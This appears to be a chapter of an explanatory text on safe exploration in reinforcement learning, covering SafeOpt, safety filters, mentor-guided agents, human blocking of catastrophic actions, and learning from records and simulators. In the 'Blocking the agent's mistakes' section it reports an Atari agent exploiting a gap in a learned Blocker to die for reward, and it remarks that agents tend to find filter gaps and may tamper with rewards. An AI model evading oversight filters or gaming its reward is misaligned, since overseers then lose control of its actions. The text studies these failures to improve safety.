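Suppose a doctor wants to find the best dose of a drug. Each dose has a safety margin, a number that is negative if the dose does harm. Nobody knows the margins beforehand, but a blood test after each dose measures them. At 10 mg the margin is at least 0.5, and the doctor assumes that it falls by at most 0.05 for every extra milligram. If so, the margin can't drop below zero within the next 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 mg, so every dose up to 20 mg counts as safe, even though nobody has taken more than 10 mg.

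Mathematicians call the assumed limit on steepness a Lipschitz constant, written L. A new dose x′ counts as safe if there is a dose x, already in the safe set, for which

l(x) − L |x − x′| ≥ 0,

where l(x) is the lowest margin at x that fits the results so far.

Each test can extend the range of doses known to be safe. If the margin at 10 mg is exactly 0.5 and actually falls by 0.03 per mg, harm begins above 26.7 mg. A test at 20 mg shows a margin of 0.2, so another 4 mg is known to be safe. At 24 mg the margin is 0.08, which allows another 1.6 mg. The doses approach 26.7 mg but never pass it. If the blood test is accurate only to within 0.05, the increases stop at 25 mg, because the true margin at the next dose might be below zero.

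Now suppose the margin falls by 0.10 per mg. Harm begins above 15 mg, but the rule still counts every dose up to 20 mg as safe, even though the margin there is −0.5. A doctor who raised the dose by 1 mg at a time would measure a margin of 0.4 at 11 mg, notice that it was falling twice as fast as assumed, and stop. But small steps help only if the margin falls steadily. If it stays at 0.5 until 14 mg and then plunges, the earlier tests give no warning.

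It is safe to assume too steep a fall, but doing so can stop learning. With L set to 0.5 and tablets in 1 mg steps, the result at 10 mg certifies only 11 mg. If the true fall is 0.03 per mg, the margin at 11 mg is 0.47, which is not enough to certify 12 mg. The patient stays on 11 mg permanently, even if 25 mg would be harmless and work better.

### How SafeOpt chooses what to try

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt. Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt estimates the unknown safety function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. The curves that fit the data lie close together near a dose that someone has tried and spread apart further away. The algorithm works as follows:

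1. Start with at least one option that someone already knows to be safe.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all results so far. For every option x, it gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The lower and upper bounds are μ(x) − βσ(x) and μ(x) + βσ(x), where β sets how cautious they are.
3. Add every option that the slope rule certifies, using the lower bounds.
4. Mark the safe options that might be the best, and those where a good result would certify something new.
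5. Try the marked option with the widest gap between its bounds, then return to step 2.

Step 5 favors uncertain options, much as UCB1 does, but only among those that have passed step 3. The widest gap is often at the edge of the safe set. In the dose example, SafeOpt might therefore go almost directly from 10 mg to 20 mg, which makes a wrong slope more dangerous than it would be for a doctor raising the dose gradually.

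Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually finds one nearly as good as the best it can safely reach. But it may miss a better option. For example, if painful settings of a medical device surround an excellent one, SafeOpt will never find the excellent one.

The algorithm can also jump from any certified option to any other. A doctor choosing a dose can do that, but a rover has to travel between locations. Murali and colleagues therefore certify a location only if the rover can also reach it and return without leaving safe ground. This requires knowing in advance where each action leads.

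### From rat data to patients

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on records from rats with spinal cord injuries. Electrodes on the spine can make the leg muscles respond, which helps rehabilitation, but bad settings slow recovery and are often painful. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 different electrode settings. The algorithm looked for the strongest muscle response while keeping every response above a threshold. An optimistic algorithm without the safety rule soon chose settings with responses below the threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the settings it could reach. A second test used film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold, and SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations.

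SafeOpt's results came from records, so no animal felt the effects of its choices. The records measured muscle activity but not pain, so a setting that produced a strong response and severe pain would have counted as excellent. This first version used the same quantity to measure safety and success, although later versions allow separate safety measures.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports the use of a successor algorithm in spinal cord stimulation for people with tetraplegia, with the aim of restoring their grip. The algorithm first enlarges the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it. After 300 to 400 rounds, the physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region. This was a medical judgment, because the algorithm cannot determine what lies beyond the settings it can certify.

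### The trouble with the guarantee

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on β being large enough. One standard formula is

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where B limits how complicated the safety function can be, R describes the size of the measurement noise, γ is the most that the trials so far could have taught, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The result is often so large that the algorithm can't certify anything new, so programmers have tended to set β to 2, 3 or 4 instead. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they knew of used some such shortcut, which voids the guarantee.

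They then tested SafeOpt on one artificial function. With β = 2, it tried something unsafe in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With β set by the formula and the correct B, which was 10, it never did. With B wrongly set to 2.5, it did so in 1,338 runs, although they had set δ to allow failures in at most 1% of runs. The table gives their results for 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each. Performance is how far the final choice rose from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

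| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, formula with correct B (10) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B too high (20) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
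| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

Most inspectors would miss the problem in the second row because the violation rate, averaged over all the functions, is below the promised 1%. On one function, the rate is more than thirteen times that limit.

The difficulty is that nobody knows how to find B. It is a norm in an abstract space of functions, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a number for it from what a doctor or an engineer knows. Their repair, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), does without it. If a trial at x gives the measurement y, a new option x′ counts as safe when

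y − E − L |x − x′| ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error and h is the safety threshold. In the dose example, a reading of 0.6 with an error of at most 0.1 would give the margin of at least 0.5. The Gaussian process now only decides which safe option to try next, so a bad model can waste trials but can't cause harm.

This is an improvement because doctors can debate a slope or a measurement error, but not B. But LoSBO's zero in the table depended on information that nobody has about an unknown drug. Fiedler and colleagues computed the steepest slope of each test function from the function itself and added 10%. As they point out, estimating the slope by experiment would require experiments that are already safe. With L = 0.05 and a true slope of 0.10, LoSBO would also certify 20 mg. It also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will eventually find a good option.

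Yang and colleagues prove that a safe zone can't grow unless data from inside it provide information about what lies outside, which requires the environment to be continuous in some way. Their method alternates between enlarging the zone and improving the model until neither can improve without the other. It caused no safety violations on classic control tasks.

Other researchers openly accept some violations. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a method that assumes nothing about the safety function and keeps violations to a nonzero rate chosen by the designer. If violations injure people, the designer is choosing an injury rate. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) goes further and certifies an option as safe if the upper bound on its estimated safety meets the threshold,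 rather than the lower bound. For options at the edge of the certified set, the estimate itself is below the threshold, so under the model they are more likely to be unsafe than safe. That may be tolerable when a violation causes brief discomfort, but it is hard to justify when people could be injured.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones, so the agent can learn with any ordinary algorithm. Automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, is a simple safety filter.

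One common filter design uses simulation to look ahead. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 meters per second and needs 1 meter to brake to a stop, and the filter checks the robot's plans every half second. A crate stands 2.5 meters ahead, and the robot is set to keep going. The filter simulates another half second of driving, which covers 1 meter, followed by full braking, which covers another. The robot would stop half a meter short of the crate, so the filter lets it continue. At the next check, the crate is 1.5 meters away. Driving for another half second and then braking would again take 2 meters, so the filter overrides the robot and brakes immediately.

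If a person starts where the crate stood and walks towards the robot at 1 meter per second, the same filter fails. After the first half second only 1 meter separates them, and the robot hits the person at about 1.2 meters per second while braking. A filter that allowed for people walking towards the robot would brake at the first check and stop the robot in time. It would also stop the robot far more often, and in a dense crowd the robot might hardly move. Yang and colleagues consider this excess caution the usual failing of filters, because people tend to design limits that are too strict.

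### Whether hard limits reduce final performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved that overriding an agent during training need not limit how good it can become, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Their paper, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, was written for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They consider the largest set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter keeps the agent in this set and changes only actions that would take it outside.

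They show that an agent training behind such a filter never fails, whatever algorithm it uses. If the algorithm would normally converge, it still does. The policy it converges on, when run with the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails. This is because the filter blocks only actions that no such policy could take, so it never rules out the best policy.

The theorem defines loss relative to the best safe policy, which may get less reward than an unsafe one. The delivery robot in the earlier example sometimes injured people in the crowded square. A perfect filter would send it around the square for a reward of 9 instead of 10, which is no loss under this definition. The definition is right if injuries are unacceptable, but it leaves out the reward given up for safety.

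The filter also has to stay on after training. The agent may never have learned to avoid the actions that the filter blocked, so without the filter, it could take them regularly.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium*. In one, the car drives to a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it circles as fast as possible without crossing a wall. They trained each version five times, for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. A filter that simulated the car's next moves, as in the crate example, allowed no violations on either task. A filter that needed less computation, using a neural network to classify states as safe or unsafe, allowed some violations, but fewer than two standard methods without filters did.

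On the first task, both filtered versions earned as much reward as the better of the two standard methods. On the second, the car with the look-ahead filter earned more reward than all the others and learned faster. The researchers suggest that an unfiltered car tends to hit the wall when it circles fast, so the filter left more training time for useful driving.

These results are evidence against the idea that hard limits must hold an agent back. But the count of zero covers only the training of the driving policy. The researchers had already built the filter by trial and error in the simulator, at a stage when crashes had no consequences. The look-ahead filter also relied on a stopped car being safe, which is true in these tasks but not always on a freeway.

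### Starting from a cautious policy

Designers may have a safe but mediocre policy instead of a list of safe actions. They can obtain one from a simulator or from records of earlier operation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that uses such a cautious policy as a fallback. The agent works under a cost limit d, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Before each step, it adds up three amounts: the cost incurred so far, the cost it expects if it takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy, and an allowance for its uncertainty. If the total reaches d, the cautious policy takes over.

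Suppose the cost limit is 10 and a robot has incurred 4 so far. It proposes a shortcut. Following the cautious policy after the shortcut is expected to add 3, and the allowance for uncertainty is 2. The total is 9, so the robot goes ahead. Later it has incurred 5 and the expected further cost is still 3, but the surroundings are less familiar, so the allowance rises to 3. The total is now 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, which exceeds the limit, so the cautious policy takes over.

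Between episodes, the agent practices in its own model of the environment. A practice run ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover where it can safely earn more. It also receives a curiosity bonus for visiting places where its model is uncertain, but the takeover rule limits what it can do to earn that bonus.

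Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the real dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. It stayed within the cost limit on all five. It also improved on the cautious policy at least as much as any other method that stayed within the limit. They then tested it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires. After training, it earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and costs stayed below the limit throughout.

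In another simulated task, they replaced the cautious policy with a handwritten rule that simply braked. The agent still stayed within the limit but learned more slowly. A fallback that already does the task passably also helps guide the agent's search for a better policy.

To account for uncertainty, Vignola and colleagues sample several possible models of the environment and accept only policies that stay below the limit in every one. Their agent has no curiosity bonus. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward and has to explore only when it would learn too little from that policy. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, it stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. On a real race car, their method improved on its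 starting policy and stayed within the limit.

Their guarantee requires enough samples that at least one closely resembles the real environment. If a random sample has a 1 in 100 chance of being close enough, 459 samples give a 99% chance of including one that is. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million samples. A sample's chance of being close enough shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the environment. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples worked in practice, and on the race car they used a group of neural networks instead. SOOPER's practical version also replaces the model in its proof with neural networks. Fiedler and colleagues' complaint about SafeOpt therefore applies to both of these newer methods, because the car runs a different algorithm from the one the proof covers.

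The experiments can't fully make up for this. Wendl and colleagues trained the race car five times. Even if no run exceeded the limit, that would rule out only failure rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. Both methods also limit only expected cost, which still allows bad individual runs. In Vignola and colleagues' race car experiment, the cost was the energy the car lost in collisions, so a car that hits the tires lightly can still count as safe if the limit is above zero.

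### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | Safe start | Smoothness | Model | What the agent must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | At least one option known to be safe | A known maximum slope and a known bound on complexity | Known limit on the noise | The safety value, after every trial |
| LoSBO | At least one option known to be safe | A known maximum slope | Known largest measurement error | The safety value, after every trial |
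| Perfect safety filter | A state from which failure is avoidable | None | Exact knowledge of all such states, in an environment that doesn't change | Which states count as failures |
| SOOPER | A policy that stays within the limit in every plausible model | Known maximum slopes for the dynamics, reward and cost | The true environment is among the plausible models | The cost, at every step |
| Vignola and colleagues' method | A policy that stays within the limit, with room to spare, in every initial model | A known bound on complexity | One sampled model is close to the truth | The cost, at every step |

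The perfect filter needs no smoothness assumption because it learns nothing about safety. Whoever built it has already supplied all of that knowledge.

### When the harm is to a person

A safe starting point is often the easiest of these assumptions to meet, since an approved dose or a parked car usually qualifies. But a dose that is safe for most people can kill someone with an allergy, and it was approved only because earlier patients took it in a trial. For some patients, no safe option exists. An algorithm that required a high chance of survival would have had no acceptable first treatment for the newborns in the ECMO trials.

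Smoothness is plausible for one drug in one patient, at least over a modest range of doses. It makes much less sense when the options are two different drugs, because no scale like milligrams measures how far apart they are. On a road, it can fail completely, since a car that passes half a meter from a pedestrian does no physical harm but may kill if it passes half a meter closer. Engineers can restore some smoothness by measuring the car's distance from the pedestrian instead of injury.

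People also change, but SafeOpt's safe set never shrinks. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail in June, a dose the algorithm certified as safe in March stays certified, although the body may now clear the drug more slowly. The proofs for filters and the two methods tested on race cars likewise assume that the environment follows fixed rules. A pedestrian who learns that robots always stop may start to step in front of them, which no earlier data would have shown.

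Measuring the harm may be the hardest requirement. After each trial, SafeOpt needs a safety measurement that worsens gradually before anyone is hurt. Liver damage can take weeks to appear, by which time the algorithm may have raised the dose several times. Death is easy to record but gives no warning. Designers therefore need a substitute that changes early, such as a blood test. The safety guarantee covers only the substitute, so it would still hold if a patient's blood tests stayed normal while the drug damaged their heart.

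Even if every assumption holds, most of these guarantees allow a small probability of failure. With δ = 0.01, a hospital that ran SafeOpt separately for 10,000 patients could give an unsafe treatment to up to 100 of them on average. LoSBO and the perfect filter allow no failures, but they assume either a strict limit on measurement error or complete knowledge of what is safe, and these assumptions hold for few treatments or roads.

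These methods suit spinal cord stimulation unusually well because the settings are numbers, the muscles respond at once, and a therapist can ask the patient whether it hurts and turn down the current. An algorithm that adjusts doses of a drug with delayed effects lacks most of these advantages, and one that drives a car can't ask the people around it for feedback.

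## Learning from mentors, records and simulations instead of trial

Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. A person needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. But the book exists only because other people went near tigers, and it can't include anything that none of them looked into.

An agent can learn about some actions without trying them. It can ask a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy, what to do. It can also ask people about imagined accidents, study records of what others did, or practice in a simulator. These methods spare people some dangerous trials, but none is sure to cover the action the agent is considering.

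### Letting a mentor explore

After proving that thorough exploration eventually leads to disaster, Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but at some steps it lets the mentor choose the action and observes the result.

Mentee has beliefs about how its environment works and about how the mentor behaves. It calculates how much it expects to learn about both by letting the mentor act for m steps, for every possible m. Its probability of handing over control is

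β = Σₘ Σₖ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] · min{1, (η/m) V(m, k)},

where k runs from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the information gain that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from m steps of mentoring, and η sets how readily it defers. The weights add up to 1, with half on one-step lessons, a sixth on two-step lessons and a twelfth on three-step lessons. Long lessons therefore count for little, but the formula never rules them out. Including the calculations from earlier steps gives the mentor a chance to finish a long lesson once it has begun.

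Expected information gain determines when the mentor acts, but not what the mentor does. If the mentor is a surgeon who would never remove a healthy kidney, Mentee won't learn from these lessons what happens when someone does. A knowledge-seeking agent might remove one to find out. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor because it goes without that knowledge.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring falls to zero and its expected reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would get from the same position. Deferring becomes rare because, as with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn. Once it rarely defers, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's way of acting would bring, so it would detect if its own plan did worse. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial beliefs include the mentor's actual policy as a possibility,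 and that Mentee plans only a limited distance ahead.

Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, was tested on a grid of 100 cells. Some cells contained dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability, and each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq and two other agents that explore thoroughly, because those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee also earned more than its mentor, although it deferred on only about 7% of steps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random, so it had to be safe but did not have to be good at the task.

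Mentee is safe in this sense only when it explores. When it follows its own plan, it may still generalize badly from what it has seen and end up in a disaster. This would not violate the guarantee, just as it would not violate asymptotic optimality, because the guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor only from the situation Mentee has already reached.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

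Plaut and colleagues use a stricter comparison, in which the agent and the mentor start in the same state and then act independently. If the mentor reaches a state with permanently high reward ("Heaven") and the agent reaches one with permanently low reward ("Hell"), the agent falls further behind the mentor at every later step. Their agent avoids this by asking for help when its situation is unfamiliar.

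They treat each situation as a point in a space of n dimensions. For a spot on an X-ray, the dimensions might be its size, density and position. At every step, the agent follows this rule:

1. A learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent keeps a list of the unfamiliar situations it has asked about. It finds the nearest one in which the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If that situation is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and adds the new situation to its list. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

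The agent also asks at random from time to time, to give the learning algorithm fresh examples.

Suppose a doctor left a 3 mm spot alone and the threshold is 0.2 mm. If the algorithm proposes leaving a 3.1 mm spot alone, the agent does so. It would ask about a 4 mm spot. It would also ask if the algorithm proposed operating on the 3.1 mm spot and the doctor had never operated on one of similar size.

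This works only if what is right in one situation is nearly right in a similar one, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L ‖s − s′‖.

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and πᵐ(s) is the action the mentor would take there. If L is 0.1 per millimeter, treating the 3.1 mm spot as the doctor treated the 3 mm one lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01. The agent doesn't need to know L, which is an advantage over SafeOpt.

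If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description of the spots would place those two cases far apart. That is true, but the agent can't tell which situations are unfamiliar until someone or something finds that description.

### Why the agent asks less and less

The proof builds up to the full problem from an easier one, in three steps called reductions:

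1. **Fewer answers.** Start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's choices and learns the right answer after every step. Now give it the answer on only about k of T steps, chosen at random. Its limit on mistakes becomes T/k times the limit for k steps with answers.
2. **From mistakes to catastrophes.** Add the rule about unfamiliar situations. The agent now acts on a wrong prediction only in familiar situations, where each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes.
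3. **From catastrophes to reward.** An agent that keeps this added risk low in general also stays close to the situations the mentor would have reached. Over T steps, it loses at most T + 1 times the limit on added risk.

In one dimension, Plaut and colleagues set k to T^(3/4) and ε to T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives about 32 mistakes and a threshold of 0.001 over a million steps, so the total added risk is about 0.03. The agent asks about 31,600 questions at random. It needs only about 1,000 more to cover every unfamiliar situation, because each answer covers a stretch about as long as the threshold. The number of questions and the lost reward both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

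The total added risk is even lower in a longer run, because an agent that expects a longer run uses a stricter threshold from the start.

The result weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. If ten examples cover one dimension, covering n dimensions at the same spacing takes 10ⁿ. The share of steps on which the agent asks is roughly T^(−1/(2n + 2)), again leaving out constants:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million | Length of run needed to bring the share down to 1% |
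|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

Even a small photograph contains thousands of numbers, so an agent that compared raw images would almost always be asking its mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions. The agent also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, but reliably detecting unfamiliar data is still an unsolved problem.

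Their agent is only as good as its mentor. The guarantee concerns reward lost relative to the mentor, and the agent cannot detect the mentor's poor habits because it never uses the rewards themselves. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But that result covers only a finite number of situations, and its limit on lost reward grows in proportion to that number.

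Mentors also have to answer before the agent acts. A surgeon in the operating room can do that, but nobody can respond to a car's request for help half a second before a collision. Their answers can be wrong too, as when a Waymo remote assistant failed to recognize an active school bus.

### Blocking the agent's mistakes

A person can also watch the agent and step in without waiting for a question. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this on three Atari games. Whenever the agent was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network called the Blocker to copy the person's decisions, and it took over from the person for the rest of the agent's training.

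| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

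Road Runner was harder because an agent that died at the right moment repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognize a death in that part of the screen, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

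Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001, or about 100 deaths per million frames. Such failures don't matter in a video game but would be very serious in a filter protecting people. An agent that gets more reward by getting past a filter will tend to find its gaps, given enough attempts.

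They also tried large penalties without blocking. The agents never stopped causing catastrophes, and in Pong the researchers traced this to forgetting, which Lipton and colleagues had described. After one agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action in a dangerous situation still varied between one in a billion and 0.3, so the Blocker has to stay on permanently.

The number of hours a person has to watch is

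C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The figure was low because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. With an agent that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

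Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing an agent in the game Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year. Their method worked best when catastrophes were simple and frequent, but the worst real accidents are usually complex and rare.

They also chose only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent, and slowed the games down so that the person could react. Neither condition holds for a truck that is already going too fast to stop. Cohen and colleagues think that if a person can recognize danger in time, blocking is better than having a mentor take over, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But they point out that a mentor may avoid some dangerous plans only because they are too complicated or unfamiliar for anyone to have thought of. The same person might not recognize such a plan as dangerous when an agent tried it.

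Later work in robotics has made more use of each intervention. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF treats the moment a person steps in as a negative reward, so the correction doesn't have to be close to the best action. Another, HIL-SERL, stores people's corrections so the robot can keep learning from them. In these systems, an operator generally still has to watch, decide when to step in and work out what to do.

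In *UniIntervene++*, a second agent does the last two of these jobs and decides when to hand control back. It learns alongside the robot, with a person as backup. This could save a lot of labor, but the second agent has to be reliable in situations it has never seen, which is where the Blocker failed.

### Asking about imagined accidents

People can often recognize that an event would be an accident without it having to happen. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that relies on this ability. The system first learns a model of how its environment responds to actions. It uses the model to make up sequences of events, and a person labels each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. A neural network learns to predict these labels, and the agent then plans its real actions using both the model and the predicted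 labels.

The system makes up four kinds of sequence:

- sequences about which several versions of the network disagree, since the answer is likely to change its predictions;
- sequences that the network rates very highly, which can expose bad behavior that it has mistaken for good;
- sequences that it rates very poorly, which provide examples of danger;
- sequences unlike any that the person has labeled before.

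In one test, an agent learned to reach a goal from a corner far from a trap, then had to start from the opposite corner, close to the trap. ReQueST's network classified every unsafe position correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that asked only about places they had visited in training never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs ended in it.

Safe exploration needs this, but the test favored the method. A program gave correct answers in place of a person. The researchers also designed the task so that only questions about places the agent could not reach in training would reveal the trap. They built the model of the environment from random actions, which may be dangerous, although they noted that safe demonstrations could replace these actions.

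In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had twenty contractors spend 160 hours in total exploring a simulated 3D arena, where the task was to collect apples without falling off the edge. The system learned a model of the arena from recordings of this exploration. Contractors then spent ten hours watching clips the model generated and drawing curves to show how good each moment was.

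Even in the best case, the standard learning agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. It then collected all three apples on average, compared with two for ReQueST. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors while they were recording. When the researchers removed the recordings that contained falls, the trained agent was about as safe, probably because the contractors had given low ratings to being near the edge, so the agent didn't need an example of going over it.

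This approach depends on some sign of danger appearing before the harm. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go. They suggest letting it drop plastic cups first and hoping that what it learns carries over to porcelain. People must also be able to recognize the danger when they see it, and the researchers doubt that people will always be able to do so with future systems that tamper with their own rewards.

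Even with this safer method, contractors reported mild motion sickness during one round of feedback because of delays in the display. Unlike the pedestrians around a test car, they had given informed consent and were paid by the hour.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) introduces DROPJ, a simpler method than ReQueST. ReQueST repeatedly generates clips, asks a person about them and retrains, which takes a lot of computing and keeps the person waiting. In DROPJ, a person plays inside the learned model for a few minutes and causes accidents there on purpose. The person then compares pairs of clips and marks whether safety was the reason for preferring one.

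The reason for a preference changes how strongly the comparison affects the agent. The system predicts that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is A's total predicted reward minus B's. For an ordinary preference, such as one for faster driving, the target probability might be 0.75, which the prediction matches when Δ is about 1.1. If the reason is that clip B is unsafe, the target might be 1, and training keeps increasing Δ.

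In tests with real users on a car-racing game, playing inside the model reduced the computation needed. Giving reasons could make the finished agent significantly safer, but sometimes made it perform worse. The agent's reward only gives unsafe driving more weight and still sets no fixed limit on harm.

DROPJ also needs recordings of the real environment to build its model. Kazantzidis and colleagues say these should include past failures or controlled ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers. Researchers cannot safely stage most injuries to people, so the model has to rely on accidents that have already happened for those.

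### Learning from hospital records

An agent can learn from hospitals' records of millions of treatments without treating anyone, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied it to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, their system recommended one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from the records which of these 25 combinations tended to precede survival.

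In a separate set of records, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the system would have recommended. This doesn't show that the doses lowered the death rate, because mildly ill patients may need little treatment, so the doctor and the system will often agree about them, and most of them survive anyway. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) looked at the treatments the system suggested for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best strategy.

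The records are least informative about treatments that doctors seldom gave. Suppose three of 1,000 patients in a similar condition received a very large dose, and all three survived. A system that relied only on the recorded survival rates would recommend the large dose to everyone. But three survivors are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a death rate as high as 63%. The doctors may also have chosen those three because they looked strong enough to tolerate the dose, and may not have recorded that reason. If no patient had received the dose, the records would contain no direct evidence about it.

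In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warn that the number of useful patient histories shrinks as the number of decisions grows. If doctors make a decision every four hours for three days and agree with a system 80% of the time, only 1.8% of patients will have received the recommended treatment at all 18 decisions. Out of 10,000 patients, that leaves about 180 for judging the full strategy. Statisticians can make some use of patients whose treatment partly matched the recommendations, but only by adding assumptions or weighting a few patients heavily.

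*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, used records to learn when doctors should add the drug vasopressin to a patient's treatment. The resulting rule would have started the drug in more patients than the doctors did, and earlier. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule were less likely to die in the hospital, after statistical adjustment for differences between patients.

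Records suit this question better because doctors already disagree about when to start vasopressin, so there are many examples of both starting and waiting. But adjustment can account only for recorded differences, so the result is a much better reason to run a randomized trial than to skip one.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that without a simulator, the only way to estimate the safety of a robot trained on recordings may be to run it and risk an accident.

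### The gap between the simulator and the world

A simulator lets an agent try actions that appear in no record, but what the agent learns is only as reliable as the simulator's model of the world. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes how a policy can perform very well in a learned simulator and fail catastrophically outside it. Training makes the problem worse than ordinary model error would, because an agent that searches for the highest simulated reward is steered toward situations where the simulator overestimates reward.

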